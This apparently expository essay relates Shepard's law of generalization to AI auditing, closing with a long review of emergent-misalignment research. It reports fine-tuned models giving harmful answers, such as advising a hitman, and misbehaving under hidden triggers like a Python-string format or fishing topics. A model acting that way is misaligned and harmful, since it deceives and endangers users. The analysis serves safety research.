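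A change of scale can't explain every difference. *An Emergent Discriminative Learning Is Elicited During Multifrequency Testing* reports that mice trained to fear a 10.6 kHz tone froze about as much to tones of 1.88, 3.75 or 15 kHz, though only six mice heard each tone. In *Discrimination training affects stimulus generalization in mice during Pavlovian eyeblink conditioning*, mice were trained to blink at a 10 kHz tone but not at a second tone. When the second tone was 4 kHz, blinking fell from 73% at 10 kHz to 30% at 2 kHz. When the second tone was 9 or 9.5 kHz, blinking didn't differ significantly between the test tones.

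### A map made from responses

Roger Shepard argued that generalization follows a simple law if researchers measure distance in the right space. *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (Shepard, 1994) gives colour as an example. Violet and red light have the shortest and longest visible wavelengths, yet people generalize more between them than between either one and green, so generalization does not fall steadily as the difference in wavelength grows.

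Shepard instead measured distance in a *psychological space*, a map of the stimuli in which similar things lie close together. Researchers build the map by *multidimensional scaling*. For every pair of stimuli, they first measure how often people or animals that learned a response to one also give it to the other, or how similar people judge the two to be. A computer program then places the stimuli on a map and adjusts their positions until more similar pairs lie closer together. Usually no map fits perfectly, so the researchers look for the one with the fewest dimensions that fits well.

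Suppose people judge red similar to yellow, yellow to green, green to blue, and blue to red, but see little similarity between red and green or between yellow and blue. Placing the four colours in that order around the corners of a square fits these judgments, because the diagonals are longer than the sides. No arrangement on a line fits them. When Shepard applied the method to similarity data for 14 colours, the colours formed a circle.

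The method uses only the order of the similarities, so it makes generalization fall with distance but doesn't determine the shape of the curve. For colours, the gradients of both pigeons and people came close to an exponential curve,

*g*(*d*) = e^(−*d*/*k*),

where *g*(*d*) is the strength of generalization at distance *d* and *k* sets how slowly it falls. Equal steps on the map reduce generalization by equal proportions. If it falls to a half after one step, it falls to a quarter after two and an eighth after three. Shepard found similar curves for other sights and sounds, and in 1987 he proposed a universal law of generalization.

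### Why the curve has this shape

Shepard explained the law as what a sensible learner should infer from one example. Suppose a bird eats a berry and gets sick. Berries of the poisonous kind occupy some region of the bird's map, which includes the berry it ate. The bird doesn't know how far the region extends in each direction, but a new berry is more likely to be in the region if it is close to the first one.

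In one dimension, the region is an interval of length *s*. If all positions that include the first berry are equally likely, an interval longer than *d* also includes a berry at distance *d* with probability 1 − *d*/*s*. An interval shorter than *d* can't include both berries. The table shows this probability for three lengths, and the average if the bird thinks all three are equally likely.

| Distance from the first berry | Length 2 | Length 4 | Length 8 | Average |
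|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For each interval length, the probability falls in a straight line until it reaches zero. The average across lengths falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because only the longer intervals reach the more distant berries.

To get an exact exponential curve, suppose the bird knows only that regions have an average length of 1/*m*. The density that assumes least beyond this, known as the *maximum entropy* choice, is *m*e^(−*ms*). A randomly placed interval is more likely to include the first berry if it is long, so among the intervals that do include it, lengths have the density *m*²*s*e^(−*ms*). Averaging over all lengths greater than *d* gives

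*g*(*d*) = ∫ (1 − *d*/*s*) *m*²*s*e^(−*ms*) d*s* = *m*² ∫ (*s* − *d*) e^(−*ms*) d*s* = e^(−*md*).

The last step substitutes *u* for *s* − *d*, which brings the factor e^(−*md*) out of the integral. The remaining integral, ∫ *u*e^(−*mu*) d*u* from zero to infinity, equals 1/*m*² and cancels the *m*² in front, leaving e^(−*md*). The constant *k* in Shepard's law is therefore 1/*m*, the average length of a region. Shepard notes that the result depends remarkably little on the density. Any density with a finite average gives a curve that falls more and more slowly, and reasonable choices give a roughly exponential one.

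This is the same averaging over hypotheses as in the number game, with intervals on a map in place of sets of numbers. Shepard assumes weak sampling, since the bird came across the berry by chance. If another bird had picked the berry at random from the poisonous kind, the size principle would favour shorter intervals, and generalization would fall faster with distance. At a distance equal to the average length of a region, it would be 0.15 instead of 0.37.

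Tenenbaum's framework extends the law to cases where the learner sees several examples. According to its size principle, a learner who sees more examples from the same range generalizes less beyond that range.

If a learner instead stored every example and added up a separate gradient around each, new examples could only strengthen its response to cases outside the range. An auditor could test which description fits a model better by giving it three similar examples of a forbidden request, then six, and checking whether it becomes more or less likely to treat neighbouring requests as forbidden.

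The derivation also shows that a concept with a sharp boundary can produce a smooth gradient. Even if the bird is certain that every berry is either poisonous or safe, its willingness to eat will change gradually with distance because it doesn't know where the boundary is. The bird can also generalize between berries that it can tell apart. Shepard describes generalization as a decision that two things, though visibly different, may be of the same kind.

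### Exponential or bell-shaped?

Some researchers dispute the exact shape of the curve. Staddon and Reid (1990), in *On the Dynamics of Generalization*, object that experimental gradients are often Gaussian (bell-shaped). Nosofsky (1988) also found a Gaussian relation between similarity and psychological distance when people identified and categorized stimuli. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed evidence from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They concluded that Gaussian curves describe most gradients better than exponential curves do, except when stimuli differ in intensity.

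The two curves differ most for very similar cases. At a distance of 0.2, e^(−*d*) is 0.82 and the Gaussian e^(−*d*²) is 0.96. At a distance of 2, the values are 0.14 and 0.02. A learner with a Gaussian gradient therefore treats near neighbours almost exactly like the training case and mostly ignores distant ones.

Shepard's averaging can't produce the rounded top of a bell curve, because its gradient is always steepest at the training case. The rounding must have another cause, such as uncertainty about where a stimulus lies on the map. Staddon and Reid suggest that a simple diffusion process may produce both the pointed and the rounded shapes.

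The best curve may also depend on the stimuli. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), a study of language models, notes that Nosofsky's model of categorization uses Gaussian similarity for dimensions that people perceive together and exponential similarity for dimensions they can attend to separately. The study therefore runs its whole analysis with both curves, which is a sensible precaution for an auditor too.

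The training case doesn't always get the strongest response. According to Ghirlanda and Enquist, when stimuli differ in intensity, animals often respond considerably more to some new stimuli than to the familiar ones. In *peak shift*, training with a nearby negative example moves the strongest response away from that example, to the far side of the positive one. If developers train a model to refuse a moderately harmful request and to help with a slightly milder one, it might refuse more harmful requests more reliably than the one it was trained to refuse. An auditor who expected refusals to peak at the training case would misinterpret this result.

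### Do vision models share the human map?

Multidimensional scaling needs a judgment or a response for every pair of stimuli. A neural network's activations already give each input a position, so researchers can measure the distances between inputs directly. *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization* (Carstensen, Favila and Frankland, 2025) tested whether these distances could replace the ones in the map built from human responses.

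The researchers used six sets of 120 images: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. Ten people had rated the similarity of each pair within a set from 0 to 10. For the same pairs, the researchers measured the cosine distance between the two images in the final hidden layer of each of 24 vision models. Some models had learned to classify images, some to match images with text, and some to find structure in images without labels.

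For each model and image set, they sorted the pairs into 100 bins by distance, averaged the human ratings in each bin and fitted four curves. The table shows *R*², the proportion of the variation that each curve explained in data not used to fit it.

| Curve | Average *R*² |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.679 |
| Exponential | 0.818 |
| Quadratic | 0.836 |
| Gaussian | 0.852 |

All three curves fitted better than a straight line in every family of models. Quadratics can bend either way, but more than 83% of the fitted ones bent as Shepard's law predicts, falling steeply and then levelling off. The Gaussian fitted best. Carstensen and colleagues count both the Gaussian and the exponential as forms of the law, so their results support a curved decline in general more than Shepard's exact formula.

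They also used multidimensional scaling to build a human map from the ratings. The models' distances explained about 87% of the variance in distances on that map. Distances based on raw pixel differences explained only 8%, and no curve reliably fitted the pixel distances better than a straight line. The models' agreement with people therefore depends on what the models learned about images, not just on similar colours appearing in the same places.

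These figures describe averages within bins. Averaging removes much of the scatter among individual pairs, and the curves fit worse when the researchers did not average the pairs. A model could therefore match the human map well overall and still misplace many images.

People consistently rated very similar pairs as more similar than the fitted curve predicted from the models' distances. Two photos of giraffes, for example, might be further apart in a model than on the human map. This happened with every model and image set. Even DreamSim, which was trained on human similarity judgments, did no better overall than the other models. The mismatch is a serious limitation for an auditor studying pairs that differ in one small detail, such as a forbidden request and the most similar permitted one.

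The human ratings are also the only responses in this study. Each gradient plots how similar people find two images against how far apart a model places them. Nobody taught a model something about one giraffe and checked whether it applied the lesson to another. Carstensen and colleagues found good evidence that the models arrange images similarly to people, but this arrangement doesn't determine how a model will generalize. A network could place giraffes exactly as people do and then learn a response that it gives to only one photo.

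### Jumps at 10 and 100

A psychological space can also stretch at the boundary between two categories. In *categorical perception*, people find it easier to tell apart two stimuli on opposite sides of a boundary than two equally different stimuli on the same side. Researchers first showed this with speech sounds in 1957. An auditor might look for the same stretching in a model and take it as a sign of a concept's boundary.

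Cacioli (2026) looked for categorical perception around the numbers 10 and 100 in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*. The study used six language models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters: two versions of Llama 3 8B, and one model each from the Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families. Cacioli gave each model the numbers from 4 to 20 in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged the activations for each number over four sentences, and measured the distance between the averages for every pair of numbers.

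One formula predicted these distances using only the difference between the logarithms of the numbers, |log *x* − log *y*|. A second formula added 1 to that difference if one number had a single digit and the other had two. With natural logarithms, the first formula gives a distance of 0.12 between 8 and 9 and 0.11 between 9 and 10. The second gives the same distance between 8 and 9, but 1.11 between 9 and 10.

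The second formula matched the order of the actual distances better in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis. The table shows how much the extra distance at the boundary raised the Spearman correlation, averaged over those layers. A negative number means the formula without a boundary fitted better.

| Stimuli and boundary tested | Change in correlation across the six models |
|---|---|
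| Numbers 4 to 20, boundary at 10 | +0.023 to +0.087 |
| Numbers 11 to 19, boundary at 15 | negative in all six |
| Numbers 70 to 130, boundary at 100 | +0.162 to +0.476 |
| Numbers 130 to 170, boundary at 150 | +0.012 to +0.042 |
| Temperatures −20 to 100°C, boundary between cold and hot at about 22°C | −0.069 to −0.009 |
| Invented words in a stated order, boundary at the position matching 10 | +0.004 to +0.017 |

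The jumps followed the way the numbers are written. Numbers gain a digit at 10 and 100 but not at 15. English speakers might switch from "cold" to "hot" at 22°C, but 21 and 23 look alike in writing, and the change of word alone did not produce a jump. The effect was very small for invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket", which had an order but no digits.

The jump does not require a change in the number of tokens, the units into which a program called the tokenizer divides text. Most of these models use more tokens for 10 than for 9, but both Llama models use a single token for each and still had the jump. Cacioli concludes that a change in the number of characters or the written form is enough.

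The temperature test is weaker evidence that verbal categories don't matter. The boundary between hot and cold is vague, as Cacioli acknowledges, and 22°C is cold for a bath but comfortable for a room. Some of the temperatures also had minus signs and one had three digits, which might have obscured a small effect. A category with a sharper boundary would be a better test.

Cacioli also asked the models to classify numbers as having one digit or two. Gemma changed its answer at exactly 10 and Qwen at 11 or 12, but the Llama, Mistral and Phi models showed no clear change near 10. Cacioli interprets this as a sign that these models have a category boundary in their activations without explicit knowledge of the category. But Mistral mostly chose whichever answer came in a particular position, so its answers are little evidence of whether it can tell the categories apart.

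Cacioli also tested whether the distinction affected behaviour in one Llama model, by shifting the model's activations along the direction that separated one-digit from two-digit numbers. The model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger changed by 0.621 when the shift was made at layer 5, but by only 0.018 at layer 16, although the jump was clearer in the later layers. An auditor may therefore see a boundary most easily in a layer where it has little effect on behaviour.

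Suppose an auditor asks a model whether an adult can safely take some number of tablets, and finds a jump in the model's activations between 9 and 10. The jump could be the model's boundary for an overdose, or it could reflect the change from one digit to two. To check, the auditor could write the numbers as words or give the dose in milligrams. If each tablet contains 50 mg, then 9 and 10 tablets become 450 and 500 mg, which both have three digits. The number of digits now changes between 50 and 100 mg, which is between one tablet and two. If the jump reflects danger rather than format, it should stay at the same dose in every version.

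The same confusion can arise without numbers. If the harmful requests in a test set are commands and the harmless ones are questions, a clean separation in the activations may reflect the difference between commands and questions rather than harmfulness. The auditor needs some pairs of requests that differ only in form and others that differ only in meaning.

### Measuring a model's own gradient

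To measure how a model itself generalizes, researchers have to teach it something about one case and then test it on others. Shepard and Kannappan (1990) did this with a small simulated network in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. The network's 20 inputs stood for stimuli along a line, such as tones of increasing pitch. Other units each responded to a narrow or wide range of neighbouring inputs, much like the intervals in Shepard's derivation.

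The researchers trained the network to respond to stimulus 10 and then tested all 20. The response fell exponentially with distance from 10. When they also rewarded the network for responding to stimulus 12, a second peak appeared there. Training it not to respond to stimulus 9 then produced a sharp drop between 9 and 10. The exponential shape is weak evidence for the law, because they had made the connections to wider units exponentially weaker. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* describes another network with a roughly exponential gradient, but it too rests on assumptions equivalent to a special case of Shepard's theory.

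Another of their simulations shows how past learning can change the shape of a gradient. The network first learned ten responses, one after another, each only to stimuli 10 to 14. It then learned a new response to stimulus 10 alone. This response fell more sharply at the boundaries of the old range, even though the new training didn't mark them. A jump in a model's gradient can therefore come from categories it learned earlier, as well as from the format of its input.

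An auditor could run a similar experiment on a language model by fine-tuning it, for example to add "Please ask the legal team first" whenever someone requests a fake review of a restaurant. An unusual response works better than a refusal because the model would rarely give it before training, whereas it might already refuse many of the test requests. The training set should include many wordings of this request. It should also include unrelated requests with ordinary answers, so that the model doesn't learn to add the sentence everywhere.

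The auditor would then test the model on a graded series, such as a fake review of a hotel, a fake reference from a landlord, an exaggerated advertisement and an honest one. Each request needs its own conversation, and the model's weights must stay fixed during the test. The auditor would record how often the added sentence appears, or its probability, and compare the results with those from the model before training. The auditor could use the same design to measure how far the effects of harmful fine-tuning spread.

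The rates below are invented, and the distances run from 0 for the trained request to 4 for the least similar one.

| Pattern | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Gaussian | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Sharp boundary | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Trained case only | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Every request | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

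The exponential and Gaussian patterns have the same rates at both ends, so a test with only the nearest and furthest cases couldn't distinguish them. The auditor also has to measure the distances separately from the rates, for instance by asking people how similar the requests are or by using the model's activations before training. If the auditor chose the distances to fit the rates, almost any steadily falling pattern could look exponential.

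Averages can mislead here too. Suppose the auditor fine-tunes ten copies of the model, and each learns a sharp boundary in a different place. The copies' average generalization would fall smoothly with distance, as the average over the bird's intervals did, even though each copy's generalization drops abruptly. The auditor should therefore plot each copy separately before averaging.

With more effort, an auditor could build a map from the model's own generalization by training a separate copy on each request in the series and testing each copy on all the others. Ten requests would need ten copies and give 90 measurements, one in each direction for each of the 45 pairs. Multidimensional scaling could then place requests closer together the more readily learning spreads between them.

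The map would not show asymmetries in generalization, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions. Like people reasoning about the disease in robins and ducks, a model might generalize more from guns to poison than from poison to guns. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the two measurements for each pair before combining them into one distance.

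## Emergent misalignment measured as a generalization gradient

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of harmful example can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. They can measure a generalization gradient for this behaviour, as they can for animals trained on a single tone.

Researchers first reported the effect in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. On new coding tasks, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user complained about her husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman.

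Across eight such questions, 20% of the tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intention behind the code mattered, as well as its content.

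The 20% figure is probably higher than the rate for questions in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original researchers picked the eight questions after seeing interesting answers to them. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a pre-registered survey of experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the survey asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various results would be. They rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. These ratings don't show what the researchers would have predicted instead, but they do show that few people had a theory that predicted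 this result.

### Distance from the training data

The original researchers found a rough gradient themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to continue lists of numbers, using continuations from a model instructed to be evil. These continuations often included numbers such as 666. They then asked the eight questions in three forms: unchanged, with a request to answer as a comma-separated list, and with that request and a list of numbers at the start. Misalignment was strongest in the third form, which was closest to the training data.

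Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured the gradient on a much larger scale. They began with 2,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. To find prompts that a model could answer harmfully, they told a small model to be evil, had it answer all 2,000, and kept the 822 whose answers scored above 50 out of 100 for harmfulness. They then fine-tuned six models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. They used 12 of the possible pairings of model and dataset.

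Before fine-tuning, the researchers recorded each model's activation at the last token of every training prompt and averaged these activations to find the centre of the training data. They then measured the cosine distance from this centre to each of the 822 test prompts. After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of at most 20, and averaged the scores in each bin.

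Answers were less harmful in the more distant bins in all 12 combinations. The average Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the pattern wasn't just because some prompts tend to produce more harmful answers.

### How good a predictor is distance?

The correlation of −0.73 describes bins, and the correlation for individual prompts is likely to be much weaker. If *r* is the correlation for individual prompts, the relation is a straight line and the rest of the variation is random, then averaging in bins of 20 gives a correlation of about

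*r* / √(*r*² + (1 − *r*²)/20).

A correlation of −0.23 across individual prompts would become −0.73 across bins. Distance would explain about half the variation between bins but only 5% of the variation between individual prompts. An auditor could use distance to choose which groups of prompts to test first, but not to declare any one prompt safe.

Li and colleagues also report the result for whichever layer gave the best correlation, which makes the figure look somewhat better than it would in practice, because an auditor who hasn't yet trained the model can't choose a layer this way. This probably isn't a serious problem, because the correlation was negative across many layers. It also held on the full set of 2,000 prompts, averaging −0.745 for four models trained on insecure code.

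The choice of distance measure matters more. For Gemma 3 27B trained on insecure code, straight-line distance reversed the result, so more distant prompts seemed to get more harmful answers. This model's activations pointed in similar directions but differed greatly in length, so straight-line distance mostly measured differences in length, which cosine distance ignores. Shepard faced a similar problem with colours.

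Another possible explanation is that some prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. A request for advice can go wrong in more ways than a request to translate a sentence. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how open-ended each prompt was. For the three sets of bad advice, open-ended prompts tended to be much closer to the training data, so distance and open-endedness are hard to separate in eight of the 12 combinations. Insecure code showed no such tendency, and the gradient still appeared. The other four combinations are therefore the best evidence that distance itself matters. Comparing near and distant prompts that are equally open-ended would help separate the two explanations in the remaining eight.

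The harmfulness scores are also imprecise. GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the researchers' hand scores on 200 answers. Two other AI judges agreed with GPT-5.4 about equally well. Random errors would mostly cancel out within a bin and would make a real gradient look weaker. The errors could create a false gradient only if they depended on distance, for example if GPT-5.4 scored answers more harshly when they resembled medical advice. Comparing GPT-5.4's scores with the hand scores separately for near and distant prompts would show whether this happened.

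### The same content in another format

If misalignment depends on closeness to the training data, changing the format of the data should change how far the misalignment spreads. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code. In the original, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation, and the model wrongly replies that they can't donate. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that decides who may donate, and the model writes one with the same mistake. They also rewrote a set of odd tastes in art and music as code, and the insecure code as conversations.

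Changing the format alone, from advice to code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The distance account predicts this drop, because most of the test questions are conversational. But the rewriting may also have made the errors seem less intentional. A false answer to a worried person looks like a lie, whereas the same error in a function could be a bug. If apparent intention matters, this difference could explain part of the drop.

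Format also affects the models' internal representations. Earlier work compared a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers to find a *misalignment direction*, and reported that this direction was nearly the same in models trained on different harmful datasets. Li and colleagues found this too when the datasets shared a conversational format. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.04.

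The researchers then tried to reduce misalignment in the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction from its activations lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. An auditor therefore can't assume that a direction found in one fine-tuned model will detect or correct misalignment in another.

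The models may still share some components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between tokens, by their connection to misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every fine-tuned model. This overlap is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because the same head can write different directions into the activations.

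In a harder test of distance, Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight original questions, which left the meaning almost unchanged. The harmfulness of the answers still varied by 52 to 74 points between versions of the same question. Distance barely predicted which versions would get more harmful answers, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12, and it did little better with paraphrases.

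A direction fitted by regression did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. But the researchers fitted it to the fine-tuned model's harmfulness scores, so an auditor can't use it to make a forecast before training.

### Has the model become a different character?

The most popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model adopts a new *persona*. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who helped discover the effect, explains that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its training text, and the helpful assistant is another character it imitates. Training the assistant to write sneaky, insecure code shifts that character toward someone who would do this to an unsuspecting user, and such a person is probably malicious in other ways too.

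Some direct evidence supports this. Betley and colleagues describe work that used sparse autoencoders and found a "toxic persona" feature. In that work, training on insecure code strengthened the feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. Evans adds that, before misbehaving, some reasoning models wrote in their reasoning that they should adopt a "bad boy persona".

Li and colleagues argue that a general change of persona can't be the full explanation, because an evil character should be evil everywhere. They compared fine-tuned models with the same models prompted with either an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the correlation between distance and harmfulness for each condition.

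| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

The averages are −0.75, −0.08 and +0.43, but the models told to be evil differed greatly from one another. Olmo had the same gradient when told to be evil as when fine-tuned, while Gemma, when told to be evil, had a strong gradient in the opposite direction. So although the averages seem to separate fine-tuning clearly from the other two, a gradient is not unique to fine-tuning, at least in Olmo.

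The result counts against the idea that fine-tuning permanently switches a model to one evil character. It doesn't rule out a milder version, in which the model moves between characters and the prompt affects which one appears. Evans describes the fine-tuned models as a mixture of this kind. The persona account also predicts a gradient if the malicious character appears more often when a request resembles the training data.

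### Why learn the broad lesson?

A model could fit the training data by writing insecure code and staying helpful otherwise. Soligo and colleagues show that this narrow solution exists by training models to learn it. They added a term to the training loss called a *KL divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Developers can use it to discourage a model from changing its answers.

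Without the added term, the models learned general misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution had a lower loss and was more stable when they disturbed it. The direction for general misalignment also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pre-training text. This suggests that a broad distinction between malicious and well-meaning behaviour was already useful for the model's predictions, and that fine-tuning could easily build on it. This is a kind of simplicity bias in which the model's existing representations determine what counts as simple.

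The same thing happens with data that isn't harmful. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a species of bird and the model gives a name that was common in the 19th century but isn't used today. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century, saying the United States had 38 states and citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, training the model to name only Israeli dishes led it to take Israel's side on political questions.

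The researchers explain the bird experiment in Bayesian terms. A 19th-century speaker is far more likely to use the old names than a modern assistant is. An assistant that is modern on every subject except birds would be just as likely to use them as the 19th-century speaker, so the likelihood is the same for both. The prior favors the 19th-century speaker, because the text a model learns from contains many people from the 19th century but presumably nobody who is modern on every subject except birds.

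### What fine-tuning does with narrow examples

This explanation leaves open why the model didn't learn a narrow concept. The training set contained only questions about birds, which a learner in the number game would take as strong evidence for such a concept. Fine-tuning may fail to use this evidence because it works like weak sampling, though this is an interpretation and not a finding of any of these studies.

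Fine-tuning usually adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss

*L* = −Σ log p(response | prompt), summed over the training examples.

The loss depends on how probable each response is given its prompt, not on how probable the prompt was. The size principle therefore doesn't apply, because a narrow hypothesis doesn't lower the loss by fitting the developers' choice of prompts.

Suppose a broad hypothesis is that the assistant gives malicious answers to every request, and a narrow one is that it does so only for coding requests. Suppose also that a tenth of all requests are about code, and that the broad hypothesis is ten times as probable as the narrow one before training. The table shows the ratio of the broad hypothesis's probability to the narrow one's after training on insecure code.

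| Coding examples seen | Only the responses count | The choice of prompts counts too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 6,000 | 10 | almost 0 |

The last column describes a learner that assumes strong sampling. Under the broad hypothesis, only a tenth of the requests answered maliciously are about code, so each coding example divides the ratio by ten. In the middle column, which describes fine-tuning, both hypotheses predict the insecure code equally well, so the ratio stays at its prior value even after 6,000 examples.

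Schreiber and Goldstein computed the loss on responses only, as did Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). Li and colleagues don't specify whether they did the same. Including the prompts in the loss might make little difference, because a hypothesis about how the assistant answers doesn't predict what users will ask. Training the same model both ways would test this.

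### Testing the interpretation

Under weak sampling, examples from outside the narrow subject should matter a lot, because only they can separate the two hypotheses. If a malicious assistant would answer an ordinary question helpfully one time in five, each helpful answer to such a question in the training data divides the ratio by five. Two would be enough to make the narrow hypothesis more probable.

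Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide a good test in *Conditional misalignment*. They mixed the insecure code with helpful answers to everyday questions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. But when the prompt told the same fine-tuned models to write their answers as a Python string, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 25% of the time, and GPT-4.1 43%.

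Another experiment used training recipes in which every dish with fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The harmless recipes had ruled out the hypothesis that the assistant is always malicious, but not the hypothesis that it is malicious whenever the sea comes up, because no training example showed it giving a good answer about fishing trips.

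The interpretation also has to predict a gradient. With only two hypotheses, the model would be equally malicious on every subject other than code. Suppose instead that there are four: the assistant is malicious about code, about all technical subjects, whenever someone wants advice, or always. Each hypothesis covers all the requests covered by the one before. If their prior probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and all four fit the training data equally well, the probability of a malicious answer is 1 for code, 0.9 for other technical questions, 0.7 for other advice and 0.4 for everything else. Shepard's law gets its falling curve from the same averaging over hypotheses. Li and colleagues' correlations are consistent with this gradient, but they would also be consistent with any other steady decline.

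More examples of insecure code should make the gradient steeper under strong sampling and leave it unchanged under weak sampling. To test this, a researcher could fine-tune copies of a model on 500, 2,000 and 6,000 different examples, train each to the same loss, and compare the gradients.

Studies of how misalignment develops during training give a partial answer. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally increased as the training loss fell. They also varied the learning rate schedule to see whether a model could learn the task equally well with less misalignment. With more than 200 test questions, no run scored more than about five points out of 100 higher on alignment than a run with a higher loss. More training thus seems to broaden the misalignment, whereas the size principle would predict that it narrows. But these runs repeated or continued training on the same data, so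 they don't replace the experiment that varies the amount of data.

The timing of misalignment is harder to explain. If the prior alone fixed the ratio between the broad and narrow hypotheses, insecure code and general misalignment should appear together. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code appeared first. They saved copies of models during training and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before the first significant sign of misalignment. Betley and colleagues also found that the models' coding diverged before their answers to other questions did.

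Part of the delay may come from the test, since a small amount of misalignment wouldn't be statistically significant. If the rest is real, the preference for the broad solution grows during training, which a fixed prior can't represent. Soligo and colleagues' findings suggest that this may happen because a model first fits the data in whatever way is quickest to reach, then shifts towards the more efficient and stable solution.

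Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, which in five of seven cases avoided detectable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues doubt this would work, because in their runs the model was still getting better at the task as misalignment rose. They studied one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, while Schreiber and Goldstein studied 12 and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Early stopping is worth trying, but developers would have to confirm that it works for their model.

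### A limit on local changes

Another explanation doesn't rely on personas or priors. To change a network's answer to one input, training has to change weights that other inputs also use. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that under certain conditions this must change the network's answers to other inputs.

A simple example is a network with two weights whose output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. A developer wants to raise the output for the input (1, 0) by 1, and the smallest change to the weights that does this adds 1 to *w*₁. The change raises the output for (3, 0) by 3 and leaves the output for (0, 1) the same, even though (0, 1) is closer to the training input in a straight line. Training on one input affects the output for another when both outputs depend on the same weights.

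For larger networks, the theorem says that

spillover ≥ *c* × (γ × *r* / σ)².

Spillover is half the average squared change in the network's outputs on the other inputs. The size of the change that the training examples require is *r*, σ measures how strongly the outputs on those examples respond to the weights, and *c* is a constant. The *overlap* γ measures how strongly the other inputs respond to the weight changes that the training examples require. It is measured along the direction of change, among those available to the training examples, that affects the other inputs least. If even that direction affects them, spillover is unavoidable. Penalizing large weight changes doesn't remove the overlap, and it didn't prevent spillover in the researchers' experiments.

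The theorem applies to training on a few examples with a squared-error loss, when the weights barely change. The bound becomes weaker as the training set grows, and the experiments used very small networks, so the theorem can't yet explain how training on 6,000 examples changes GPT-4o. It also doesn't predict whether a change in the model's answers will be harmful.

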